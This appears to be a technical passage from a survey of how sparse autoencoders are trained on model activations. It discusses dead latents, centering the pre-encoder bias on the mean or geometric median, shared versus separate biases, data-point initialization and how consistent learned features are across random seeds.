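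A rough calculation shows that the bias cannot get close to a mean of 80,000 in 100,000 training steps. Adam, the usual optimizer for SAEs, moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. At 0.001, the highest rate in the researchers' sweep, a bias entry can move about 100 in 100,000 steps. If most of the mean lies in a few dimensions, that is a fraction of one percent of the distance. The measured progress after 100,000 steps was below 0.3% on AlphaFold3 and on the two other high-γ layers they followed, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and ESM3.

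Gao and colleagues found that the learning rate of b_pre could vary over an extremely wide range with little effect on quality. Their inputs have length one and b_pre starts at the geometric median, so it barely has to move.

AuxK doesn't solve the problem either. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, the bias approached the mean at the same speed with and without it, at every γ from 8 to 50. AuxK does reduce collateral death up to a γ of about 20, because it gives outranked latents a gradient that helps keep them above zero. At a γ of 30, the pre-activations fall too steeply for this to work, and collateral death is as common as without AuxK.

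The results at γ = 40 are mixed. In one synthetic experiment, AuxK reduced the number of dead latents to that of a centered SAE, but took about 800,000 steps. In another, with 8,192 latents and k = 64, more than 84% of the latents stayed dead at every learning rate except the highest.

### What centering changes

Simon and colleagues call their remedy mean-centering, but by default they start the bias at the geometric median. Without any auxiliary loss, this lowered the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On layer 24 of ESM3, the share of dead latents was still near zero after training, compared with about 75% without centering and about 25% with AuxK alone.

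The researchers tested one middle layer from each of their main models, and centering eliminated the dead latents caused by the activation mean in all of them. Only Evo1 still had many dead latents, because its activations vary in few directions.

A low dead count is of little use if the additional latents represent nothing. For ESM3, the researchers therefore counted how many of 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, at least one latent could detect with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.) They repeated this for three dictionary sizes with k = 16:

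| Latents | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered SAE with 2,048 latents detected 100 of the 187 concepts, while the largest uncentered SAE, four times its size, detected 73. The number of live latents may not fully explain the difference. If about 75% of the larger SAE's latents were dead, as in the k = 64 run on the same layer, it had about 2,000 live ones, roughly as many as the centered SAE has in total. Its live latents were therefore probably worse at detecting concepts too. The 187 concepts include only those that an earlier study had detected at least moderately well in the related model ESM2.

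The synthetic data allow a more direct test because the true directions are known. For each true direction, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity with any learned decoder direction. At γ = 40, these similarities averaged 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. Centering also lowered the reconstruction error about tenfold.

Another metric, the monosemanticity score, uses an independent model to measure how similar the inputs that most strongly activate a latent are to each other. On ESM3, about 5,000 of 8,192 latents had a nonzero score with centering, compared with about 1,500 without it. The number with a score above 0.5 only doubled, so many of the additional latents respond to fairly mixed inputs.

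Centering also makes the learning rate easier to choose. On synthetic data with γ = 40, fewer than 6% of latents were dead in centered SAEs at learning rates spanning two orders of magnitude, and the similarity to the true directions was at least 0.98 throughout. But Simon and colleagues also warn that too high a learning rate can kill latents whatever the starting bias. Too strong a sparsity penalty can also kill them. In a centered ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the highest L1 penalty they tried killed about 80% of latents, although none had been dead at the start.

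With JumpReLU, centering reduced the share of dead latents from 63% to zero on the vision model DINOv2-L and from 68% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The share also reached zero on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, but there more than 640 latents were active per input, against a target of 64. An SAE with so many active latents will almost always have few dead ones, so those two results are weak evidence for the effect of centering.

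GPT-2 and Pythia hardly benefit from centering because their middle layers have a low γ. Even on GPT-2's worst layer, where centering lowers the share of latents dead at the start from 33% to zero, training achieves much the same result without it. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that fewer than 1% of latents were dead after training from zero biases. A zero start is reasonable for a language model layer with a low measured γ, but these results don't show that it would work for protein or vision models.

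LayerNorm is a poor substitute for centering. When Simon and colleagues normalized each ESM3 token and rescaled it to a length of √d, the share of latents that were dead after training fell to about 20%, possibly because a shorter mean is quicker to learn. But that SAE detected fewer biological concepts than the uncentered one. On synthetic data with γ = 40, the same treatment left most latents dead and worsened recovery of the true directions.

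### When the mean is worse than no centering

In 15 of the 19 models in the study by Simon and colleagues, the mean and the geometric median are so close that it does not matter which one the bias starts from. In the other four, two vision models and two text encoders, a small fraction of tokens have extremely long activation vectors. These tokens make the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of the four models, they also shift the mean well away from the direction of the typical token, and its cosine similarity with the median is only 0.29 to 0.72.

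The table gives the share of latents that are dead at the start for each of these models, at the layer where the two choices differ most:

| Model | Bias at zero | Bias at the mean | Bias at the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

On three of the four, starting at the mean is worse than not centering at all. The four-point example shows how this can happen. Its three ordinary points lie around the origin, so they have almost no common offset. Centering is meant to remove a common offset, but subtracting the mean here adds one by moving the points to (−24.5, 1), (−24.5, −1) and (−25.5, 0), which all point in nearly the same direction.

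Spikes on single tokens are harmless to an uncentered SAE, but subtracting the mean can make them harmful because they distort the mean. The fewer tokens there are per spike, the larger the distortion. For instance, LLaMA2-7B's first-token value of about 2,600 raises the mean of its dimension by only about 0.6 in texts of 4,096 tokens, but by about 41 in texts of 64 tokens. For comparison, a typical token's activation vector, with 4,096 entries of magnitude 0.2, has a norm of only about 13.

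Normalizing the length of each token's activation vector first should make the mean much safer, because no token can then contribute more than any other. The choice between mean and median therefore matters most for SAEs trained on raw activations. The figures in the table cover only the start of training at the worst layers, and Simon and colleagues do not report how many dead latents would revive after a bad start from the mean.

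On these four models, the researchers got essentially the same results with other robust averages, namely trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values, and the median of each dimension taken separately. They prefer the geometric median because it requires no decision about how much to trim, and because they consider it affine-equivariant, meaning that it moves with any linear change of coordinates. That is true for shifts, rotations and uniform scaling, but not for stretching a single axis, which changes some distances more than others. The geometric median still has an advantage over the median of each dimension, which does not follow rotations. It is also a better default than the mean, because it needs only a few hundred tokens and did at least about as well on all 19 models.

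## Using one shared bias or separate encoder and decoder biases

Starting the pre-encoder bias at the centre of the data assumes that the SAE has such a bias, and some don't. In the shared design, the SAE subtracts a vector b from the input before encoding and adds the same vector back after decoding:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

In the separate design, the encoder reads x directly, and the output has a bias of its own:

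z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues used one shared bias, but the team's later setups keep the encoder and decoder biases separate, and its notes give no reason for the change. SAELens, an open-source training library, controls this choice with a single option, `apply_b_dec_to_input`. The library's guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, turns it on in its sample configuration for a ReLU SAE. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a member of another early SAE team, describes a third arrangement, in which that team's SAEs had an encoder bias but added nothing to the output.

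| Recipe | Encoder reads | Has b_enc | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | x − b | Yes | b |
| Gao and colleagues, ReLU | x − b | Yes | b |
| Gao and colleagues, TopK | x − b | No | b |
| Mudide and colleagues | x − b | No | b |
| Simon and colleagues | x − b | Yes | b |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | x | Yes | b_dec |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | x | Yes | b_dec |

### Why both designs can express the same functions

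As long as b_enc is free, the choice makes no difference to what an SAE can compute. Multiplying out the shared encoder gives

W_enc(x − b) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b)

Subtracting a shared bias b from the input shifts the pre-activations by −W_enc b, a constant vector that the encoder bias can absorb. Any shared SAE therefore becomes a separate one with b_dec = b and a new encoder bias of b_enc − W_enc b, and any separate SAE becomes a shared one with b = b_dec and a new encoder bias of b_enc + W_enc b_dec. Both conversions leave the pre-activations unchanged, so the activations, reconstruction, L1 penalty and L0 also match, whether the sparsity rule is ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU. Both designs have n + d bias parameters.

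In the earlier example with three latents, b was (1, 1) and the encoder rows were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The equivalent separate encoder bias is (−1, −1, −1.4). For x = (7, 9), W_enc x is (7, 9, 11.4), and adding the bias gives (6, 8, 10), as before.

The conversion also works on a trained SAE, which is useful when moving weights between libraries. Changing the SAELens option without converting b_enc would shift every pre-activation by w_i · b. The two designs are equivalent only in exact arithmetic. If the mean is large, the separate design computes two large numbers that nearly cancel, and rounding in a low-precision format can lose part of the signal.

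### What changes without an encoder bias

The proof relies on b_enc to absorb the term W_enc b. Without b_enc, a ReLU latent in the shared design is active only when w_i · (x − b) > 0, so every latent's activation boundary passes through the point b. An input equal to b activates no latents, and the SAE returns b.

Sharing one bias limits the functions an SAE can represent, even in one dimension. An SAE with separate biases can compute max(x − 1, 0) using one ReLU latent with weights of 1, an encoder bias of −1 and a decoder bias of 0. An SAE with one shared bias b and no b_enc can change slope only at x = b, where its output must be b. The target function changes slope at x = 1, where its value is 0, so the shared-bias SAE can't reproduce it with any number of latents.

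Removing b_enc from the separate design, by contrast, makes all the boundaries pass through the origin and leaves the encoder with no way to compensate for the activation mean.

TopK SAEs seem to work well without b_enc if they keep the shared bias. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with about 131,000 latents and k = 32. The final error was the same with and without b_enc, but convergence was slightly slower without it. They suspect that the encoder's learning rate may have affected the comparison, but did not investigate further. They attribute the equal error to TopK setting a cut-off for each input, like a JumpReLU whose threshold adapts so that exactly k latents pass. A ReLU SAE has no such cut-off and needs negative encoder biases to suppress weak, spurious activations.

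### A centred start with separate biases

Applying the conversion to a shared SAE with b = μ and b_enc = 0 gives the centred start for the separate design:

b_dec = μ

b_enc = −W_enc μ

If the geometric median is the better centre, it replaces μ in both lines. The encoder bias depends on the encoder weights, so it has to be computed after those weights are initialized and scaled.

Setting only b_dec is an easy mistake in the separate design, because in the shared design that one assignment adjusts both the encoder and the decoder. With separate biases, it corrects the first reconstructions but leaves the pre-activations unchanged, so the mean still causes the same latents to be dead. Setting only b_enc lets the latents respond to the input's content, but they must reconstruct the mean themselves until b_dec has learned it. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe resembles this second case because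 it sets only b_enc from data.

The two centred initializations compute the same function at step zero but may not stay equally well centred during training. If training changes an encoder row by a vector Δ, the latent's average pre-activation stays the same in the shared design with b = μ, because the average of Δ · (x − μ) is zero. In the separate design it shifts by Δ · μ, because b_enc was computed for the old row and still has to be adjusted.

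If encoder rows have length one, changing a row by a length δ in the direction of the mean shifts the latent's average pre-activation by δγ√d standard deviations of its signal. With δ = 0.001, the shift is about 0.03 for a GPT-2 layer with γ = 1, and about 0.3 for AlphaFold3, where γ is 15 and d is 384. A few such changes in the same direction could stop a latent from activating on most AlphaFold3 inputs. This is deduced from the equations rather than measured, but it suggests that when γ is high and the SAE has separate biases, it is safer to subtract the mean from the data itself.

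### How the gradients differ

Training follows gradients, which depend on how a function is parameterized, so two SAEs that start as the same function can still learn differently. The encoder bias has the same gradient formula in both designs, so the difference lies in the other bias. With e = x − x̂ again standing for the error, the separate decoder bias has the gradient

∂L/∂b_dec = −2e

The shared bias appears in the encoder as well as the decoder, so its gradient has two terms:

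∂L/∂b = −2e + 2 Σ s_i (d_i · e) w_i

The sum runs over all latents, but s_i is zero for inactive ones. The first term comes from the decoder and moves b to reduce the error directly. The second comes from the encoder and accounts for how shifting b in a given direction lowers the pre-activation of every latent whose encoder row points that way.

The encoder-side and decoder-side terms can cancel. In the earlier ReLU example with b_enc at −9, only the third latent was active and the error was (5.4, 7.2). The decoder-side term is (−10.8, −14.4). Since d_3 · e = 9, the encoder-side term is 18 × (0.6, 0.8) = (10.8, 14.4), so the shared bias gets no gradient. Moving b along the third direction would add to the output exactly as much as it removed from the latent's contribution. With separate biases, b_dec would get a gradient of (−10.8, −14.4) on the same input.

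If each encoder row equals its decoder direction and the active directions are perpendicular to each other, the shared bias learns only from the part of the error that the active latents cannot represent. This would further slow the learning of the shared bias at high γ, because the latents that fire on every input early in training point along the mean.

An L1 penalty also adds −λ Σ s_i w_i to the gradient of the shared bias b. Gradient descent therefore moves b toward the rows of the active latents, which lowers their activations. With separate biases, the penalty has no direct effect on b_dec.

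The additional term takes little compute because Gao and colleagues sum the pre-activation gradients over the whole batch and then multiply by the encoder weights once, instead of once per input.

### Whether a stuck latent can recover

Training cannot update the weights of a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input. In the shared design, however, the pre-activation, w_i · (x − b) + b_i, also depends on b. If b moves by Δ, the pre-activation changes by −w_i · Δ. When it is negative because the latent's row w_i points away from the mean, moving b toward the mean raises it, and the latent may eventually fire.

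In the separate design, a latent's pre-activation is w_i · x + b_i, which contains the latent's own parameters but not b_dec. When the latent is dead, the gradients of those parameters are zero, so ordinary training cannot revive it. AuxK doesn't help because it applies ReLU first, and weight decay on both w_i and b_i shrinks the pre-activation without changing its sign.

The closest experimental test is the frozen-bias run by Simon and colleagues, in which the highest pre-activations of the permanently negative latents stayed completely flat throughout training. An encoder in a separate-bias design is in the same position as one with a frozen bias, so the result supports the deduction. The match is imperfect because freezing a shared bias also prevents the autoencoder from learning a constant term in its output, which a separate b_dec could still provide. This difference cannot help latents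 that are already stuck, but it could change how many others die later.

A moving bias also adds to collateral death. Fewer live latents fell below zero in the run with a frozen bias, though Simon and colleagues consider this a secondary effect.

This is consistent with the low dead count that Anthropic reported in April 2024 for separate biases starting at zero. For γ = 1, the formula Φ(−C/γ) predicts that only about one latent in 100,000 is never positive at the start, so almost none need reviving. The two designs should give different dead counts at high γ. At γ = 20, about 42% of latents are never positive at the start, and with separate biases and no rescue methods, all of them should stay dead however long training runs.

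Anthropic's January 2025 recipe protects against this by initializing b_enc from data and penalizing latents that do not fire. The printed formula for the penalty uses the latent's activation, which is zero when the latent does not fire. An implementation has to use the pre-activation instead, as the name "pre-act loss" implies, so that the gradient reaches the encoder of a latent far below its threshold.

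### How little has been tested directly

No published experiment appears to compare shared and separate biases in otherwise identical SAEs. The available ablations either remove a bias or change several things at once.

Bricken and colleagues originally argued for an input bias based on toy experiments. If their toy SAEs already had an encoder bias, then by the equivalence proof the input bias cannot have let the SAEs express anything new, and the benefit must have come from easier training. But Bricken and colleagues say they offer intuition and anecdotal evidence for their design choices, not rigorous ablations.

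*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares models with and without biases on data whose true dictionary is known. Biases had no statistically significant effect on reconstruction, L0, or recovery of the true latents and dictionary, except in a model with an additional hidden layer in its encoder. Without a bias, that model recovered the latents better but used more of them. This comparison again tests only the presence of biases, so it doesn't show whether sharing one matters.

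Training both designs on the synthetic data of Simon and colleagues at γ = 20, starting from zero and with no auxiliary loss, would test the deduction directly and take little compute. If it is right, the number of permanently negative latents will eventually fall in the shared design but never drop below its starting value in the separate one.

### Ultralow-density latents and the pre-encoder bias

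One observation about the shared bias in trained language-model SAEs began with a cluster of latents that Bricken and colleagues found firing about once in ten million tokens. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, found a similar cluster when replicating their work and described it in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023).

Nanda's SAE had 16,384 latents and read the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder rows of these rare latents were nearly identical, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average, but their decoder directions had little in common. Removing them lowered the share of the language model's loss that the SAE recovered only from 92% to 91%. A second SAE, trained from another random seed, produced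 nearly the same average encoder direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the first. When Nanda forced the weights to be perpendicular to the shared direction, a new cluster formed around a different direction.

Anthropic reported in February 2024 that almost all the encoder weight of these latents was on a small number of neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Useful latents had similar weights on those neurons but also large weights elsewhere. The team hypothesized that the rare latents never found a useful decoder direction, so whenever one fired, the gradient pushed its activation down, until its weights on the other neurons were close to zero.

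The pre-encoder bias would explain why the failing latents have similar remaining weights. After the SAE subtracts b, each weakly active neuron has a nearly constant, nonzero value. An encoder weight of the opposite sign adds a nearly constant negative amount to the pre-activation on every input, so it works like a second encoder bias. If c is the constant part of the encoder's input, a step of plain gradient descent that lowers b_enc by η also lowers the pre-activation by about η‖c‖² through the weights. All the failing latents receive the same c, so their encoder rows end up pointing the same way.

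A reader of Nanda's post had independently suggested that the latents were converging on whichever direction lets them fire as rarely as possible. The same reader checked the encoder biases in Nanda's SAE and was surprised that those of the latents in the cluster were not unusually negative. One would expect this if the weights were supplying the negative bias. In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues plotted, however, the rare latents did have large negative encoder biases, so the weights can't be the only source of negative bias there.

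Anthropic says that it confirmed some implications of its account on larger models but gives no figures. It attributes the dead latents to the L1 penalty, not the shared bias. In its view, the penalty kills latents before they learn a useful direction, and the similar encoder rows are a by-product. Separate biases also wouldn't stop the encoder weights from acting as a second bias. An encoder that reads x directly receives the full activation mean as a constant part of its input, so its weights can have this effect wherever that mean is large.

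### Transcoders need separate biases

A transcoder is an SAE variant that predicts one activation from another, such as an MLP layer's output from its input. Its input x and target y have different means, μ_x and μ_y, and may have different numbers of dimensions, in which case no single vector can be both subtracted from x and added to the prediction of y.

A shared bias is possible if the input and output dimensions match, but it has no good starting value. Starting b at μ_y centres the output but shifts latent i's pre-activation by w_i · (μ_x − μ_y). When the two means are perpendicular, μ_x − μ_y is longer than μ_x, so the encoder's input is less centred than if b had started at zero. Starting b at μ_x centres the encoder's input but adds the wrong constant to every prediction. A free b_enc could correct the shifts, but latents that start out negative on every input get no gradient.

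Anthropic's January 2025 equations cover this case by giving the input and output their own dimensions and using only b_enc and b_dec. The centred start then takes one mean from each side:

b_dec = μ_y

b_enc = −W_enc μ_x

A TopK transcoder without b_enc needs a pre-encoder bias initialized to the input mean μ_x and a separately trained decoder bias initialized to the output mean μ_y. Predicting how many latents would start dead without centering requires measuring γ on the transcoder's input, because the output mean doesn't affect the pre-activations at initialization.

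## Choosing the decoder's starting directions: random or drawn from data

Once the biases are in place, each latent needs a decoder direction to start from. The default is to draw it uniformly from the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length one. Normalizing a vector of independent standard normal numbers does this, because the normal distribution is the same in every direction. (Uniform numbers between −1 and 1 would favour the diagonals, because a cube extends furthest at its corners.)

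The decoder's starting directions can be drawn at random, without regard to the activations. But activations are spread very unevenly through space, so the alternative is to use some of them as the starting directions.

### How close each start comes to a feature

In d dimensions, the cosine between a random unit vector and a fixed feature direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For 1,024 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.03, so a random decoder direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. Having many latents helps only a little, because the closest of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.12 with the feature, and the closest of a million has about 0.15.

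If an activation is the sum of five nearly perpendicular unit vectors, one per feature, its dot product with each is about 1 and its length is about √5. Its cosine with each feature is therefore about 1/√5, or 0.45. A latent that starts in this direction mixes five features, and training has to remove four of them, but it starts much closer to all five than a random direction would.

The advantage of drawing directions from data depends on how many features are active at once and how unequal they are. If one of the five is four times as strong as the others, the drawn direction has a cosine of 0.89 with the strong feature and 0.22 with each weak one. If 64 equally strong features are active, its cosine with each is only 0.125, about the same as that of the closest of 16,384 random directions.

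Directions drawn from data can also miss rare features. If a feature is active on a share q of tokens, the probability that it is missing from all n sampled activations is about e^(−nq). In a sample of 16,384, a feature active on 1% of tokens appears about 160 times, but one active on a single token in 100,000 has an 85% chance of being absent. A sample of 524,288 lowers that chance to 0.5%, so the problem is smaller for large dictionaries, which draw more samples.

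### Peigné's toy experiments

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, a project for the SERI MATS research training programme, Peigné tested data-based initialization on synthetic data. The data compressed 256, 512 or 1,024 true features into 128 dimensions, and the SAE had as many latents as true features. The score was the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which is the highest cosine similarity between each true feature and any learned direction, averaged over the true features.

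Peigné compared four starts:

- Xavier initialization, which draws random numbers scaled to the size of the layer.
- Orthogonal initialization, a random start whose directions together cover all dimensions equally.
- A random sample of raw data points.
- The axes given by a singular value decomposition of such a sample.

Decoders initialized from raw data points began with an MMCS of about 0.65, compared with less than 0.30 for the orthogonal start. The lower figure is about what we would expect by chance, since the closest of 256 random directions to a given direction in 128 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.25, and the closest of 1,024 has a cosine of about 0.29.

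The raw-data start lost its lead as MMCS rose. It reached 0.95 sooner than the orthogonal start with 256 and 1,024 features, but later with 512. Above 0.95, the orthogonal start was faster in every setting. Peigné suspected that the last few hundredths of MMCS depended on rare features, which were either missing from the sample or masked by more common ones.

To capture rare features, Peigné initialized between 0.1% and 20% of the dictionary with vectors chosen by one of three methods. One was to subtract the batch mean from a random data point. Another was to cluster the data and subtract from a point the centre of its cluster. The third was to look for outliers, on the assumption that rare features are easier to see in unusual points.

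With 512 features, the cluster method reached an MMCS of 0.99 about 10% sooner than the orthogonal start when clusters supplied 5% of the dictionary. This was the best of many results, which varied erratically. Outliers beat the orthogonal start when they supplied 10% or 20% of the dictionary, but not 15%. A real effect would be unlikely to disappear and return like that, so the 10% speedup is probably partly luck, and Peigné warns readers not to conclude much from these runs.

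Choosing directions is easier when resampling during training than at initialization, because the inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly are likely to contain features that the dictionary still lacks. This signal isn't available before training.

### Anthropic's blended start

In the October 2025 issue of its *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic applied the idea to real language models and called it Data Point Initialization. Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, recommends the same procedure and credits it to both Anthropic and Peigné. It has five steps:

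1. Pick n activations at random, one for each latent.
2. Compute their mean μ and subtract it from each.
3. Blend each centered activation with a random vector r: w = p(x − μ) + (1 − p)r.
4. Use the n blended vectors as the encoder rows.
5. Set the decoder to the transpose of the encoder.

The random vector comes from Kaiming initialization, which draws entries with a variance that depends on the number of inputs. Anthropic used p = 0.8 for SAEs and p = 0.4 for weakly causal crosscoders, a variant that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of latents. Stevens infers from this difference that no single p suits every case.

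The effect of p also depends on the lengths of the two vectors. If they are equally long and perpendicular, the cosine between the blend and the data point is 0.97 at p = 0.8 and 0.55 at p = 0.4. But a Kaiming vector with an entry variance of 2/d has a length of about 1.4, whereas Stevens recommends scaling activations to an average length of √d, which is 32 in 1,024 dimensions. If the centered activations are about that long, even p = 0.4 gives a cosine of 0.998, and the random part hardly affects the direction. Anthropic doesn't specify the lengths, so anyone who copies its values should first scale both vectors to the same length, or at least check the resulting cosine.

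Anthropic tested initialization from data points on a pretraining-only version of Claude Haiku 4.5. In its largest SAE, with 524,000 latents, L0 fell by about 17% and mean squared error by about 4%. The two normally trade off, so improving both is a real gain. The gains for the crosscoders were smaller, about 1% in L0 and 2.3% in mean squared error. More elaborate ways of sampling the data points did not consistently do better.

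A default should have more evidence than this. Anthropic doesn't report dead-latent counts or results from repeated runs. It also doesn't specify the initialization it compared against, so some of the gain could come from copying the directions into the encoder. It asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

The early lead may have disappeared in Peigné's experiment because Peigné trained the SAE until it had recovered nearly every feature. Training an SAE on a large language model probably stops far short of that point, so an early lead could last to the end, which would explain the gain in final quality. The larger sample also contains more of the rare features.

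### Why the data must be centered first

Raw activations all include the activation mean, so they share a component in the same direction. If tokens have similar lengths, the average cosine between two raw activations is γ²/(1 + γ²). This is 0.5 at γ = 1 and 0.996 at γ = 15, where γ = 15 is roughly AlphaFold3's value. A dictionary initialized from raw AlphaFold3 activations would therefore start with thousands of nearly identical directions.

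The offset also makes the data point less similar to its features. In the example with five features, suppose the activation contains a perpendicular offset γ times as long as the rest. The cosine with each feature then falls from 0.45 to 0.45/√(1 + γ²), which is 0.32 at γ = 1 and 0.03 at γ = 15. With the larger offset, the data point is no closer to its own features than a random direction in 1,024 dimensions.

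*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) measured how centering affects k-means centroids, which are the averages of clusters of similar activations. Centering reduced the average cosine between centroids from 0.362 to 0.002 on layer 6 of the language model Pythia-160M, and from 0.298 to about zero on the vision model DINOv2.

Centering the starting directions does not replace centering the input. The five steps do not make the encoder rows perpendicular to μ, so with zero biases and a high γ, most of the dictionary can still be dead at the first step, even if its directions are well chosen.

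On models with a few extremely long activations, the geometric median is again the safer centre. Such activations can also waste latents. In texts of 64 tokens, a sample of 16,384 activations includes about 256 first tokens, and if all of those carry the same spike, 256 latents start in almost the same direction. Leaving first tokens out of the sample avoids this. (Activations that vary in only a few directions call for a different remedy, which restricts the start to their principal components.)

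### How far the random draw decides the final dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the starting directions affect which dictionary an SAE learns or only how quickly it learns it. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed for the initial weights differed.

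Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing the latents of one with those of the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

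By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Before training they would have shared practically none, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.15. So the data caused 42% of the latents to match despite their unrelated starting directions, while the rest depended on the seed. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this share levelled off above zero as seeds were added, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched even with more seeds. Overlap between SAEs fell with more latents and with a larger k, and rose with longer training.

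Many of the unshared latents capture real features. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fires. The latent paired with it in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it and responds to something else, so a researcher with only that second SAE might never find this feature.

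Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They report an average absolute cosine of about 0.80 after Hungarian matching for TopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, 500 million tokens and three seeds. This is compatible with the 42%, which is a share above a threshold rather than an average cosine and comes from a dictionary twice the size. They also selected the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is what careful tuning can reach rather than what a typical run achieves.

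Agreement was much higher for latents that fired more often. The average cosine between partners was 0.51 for the rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent group. A latent that fires once per million tokens is active only about 500 times in a run of this length, so it has few opportunities to move away from its random start.

Song and colleagues also cite a theorem showing that the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its directions, under certain conditions. Reconstruction must be exact with at most k active latents, and the number of examples must grow with the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. For 16,384 latents and k = 64, that is more than 10^360 examples. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary for an actual SAE, although smaller datasets may also be enough because the condition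 is only a sufficient one.

Their synthetic experiments show one way uniqueness fails. TopK SAEs with exactly as many latents as true features recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. With 160 latents for 80 features, SAEs still matched the true directions at 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77 because their spare latents differed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, varying only the initialization. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training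 for 10 billion tokens instead of 1 billion lowered the share in this last group only to about 8%.

Removing the latents that rarely reappeared harmed the reconstruction far less than removing the others, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower firing rate. Together, these latents' directions spanned much the same subspace in every SAE. This suggests that each run finds the same region of activation space and divides it along different axes.

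A synthetic test supports this explanation. Of 100 true features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Better starting directions would not make the 20 identifiable, because many sets of axes describe the plane about equally well.

The random seed affects the final dictionary most directly through dead latents. Without an auxiliary loss, a latent that stays dead throughout training keeps its random initial direction. If 72% of latents are dead, the figure for AlphaFold3, two SAEs trained from different seeds could share little more than the remaining 28%.

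Differences in dead latents may also partly explain why studies disagree about which sparsity rule makes SAEs more consistent across seeds. Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), described its training as robust to the seed, but it compared only two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose point out that its SAEs were smaller and used ReLU.

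All these comparisons rely on the latents' directions. Two latents with similar directions can still affect the network differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test on the network's output.

### When a shared seed looks like agreement

Two SAEs that start from the same random directions can match because neither has moved far from them. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) may have had this problem in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. They studied how pruning a language model, that is, setting some of its weights to zero, changes its features. They trained TopK SAEs with three to five seeds for each of three models and their pruned versions.

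Between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched, meaning that each was the other's nearest neighbour with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between SAEs trained on an original model and a lightly pruned one, 50% to 80% matched. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the seed is a small source of noise compared with the real effects of pruning. But they used seed 0 for both SAEs in the pruning comparison. If that gave both SAEs the same starting directions, much of the match may come from initialization.

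Two details support this suspicion. The SAEs trained on activations from only 1.5 million tokens, and Paulo and Belrose found that short training lowers the overlap between seeds. The rarest latents also appeared to survive pruning best. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Across different seeds, Song and colleagues found that frequent latents matched more often than rare ones. Rare latents get the fewest updates, so they would stay closest to their starting directions and match most often when SAEs share an initialization, but least often when they don't.

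Borobia and colleagues instead suggest that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialized ones. Repeating the comparison with a different seed on each side would decide between the two explanations.

The same problem affects public SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 depended on this shared seed.

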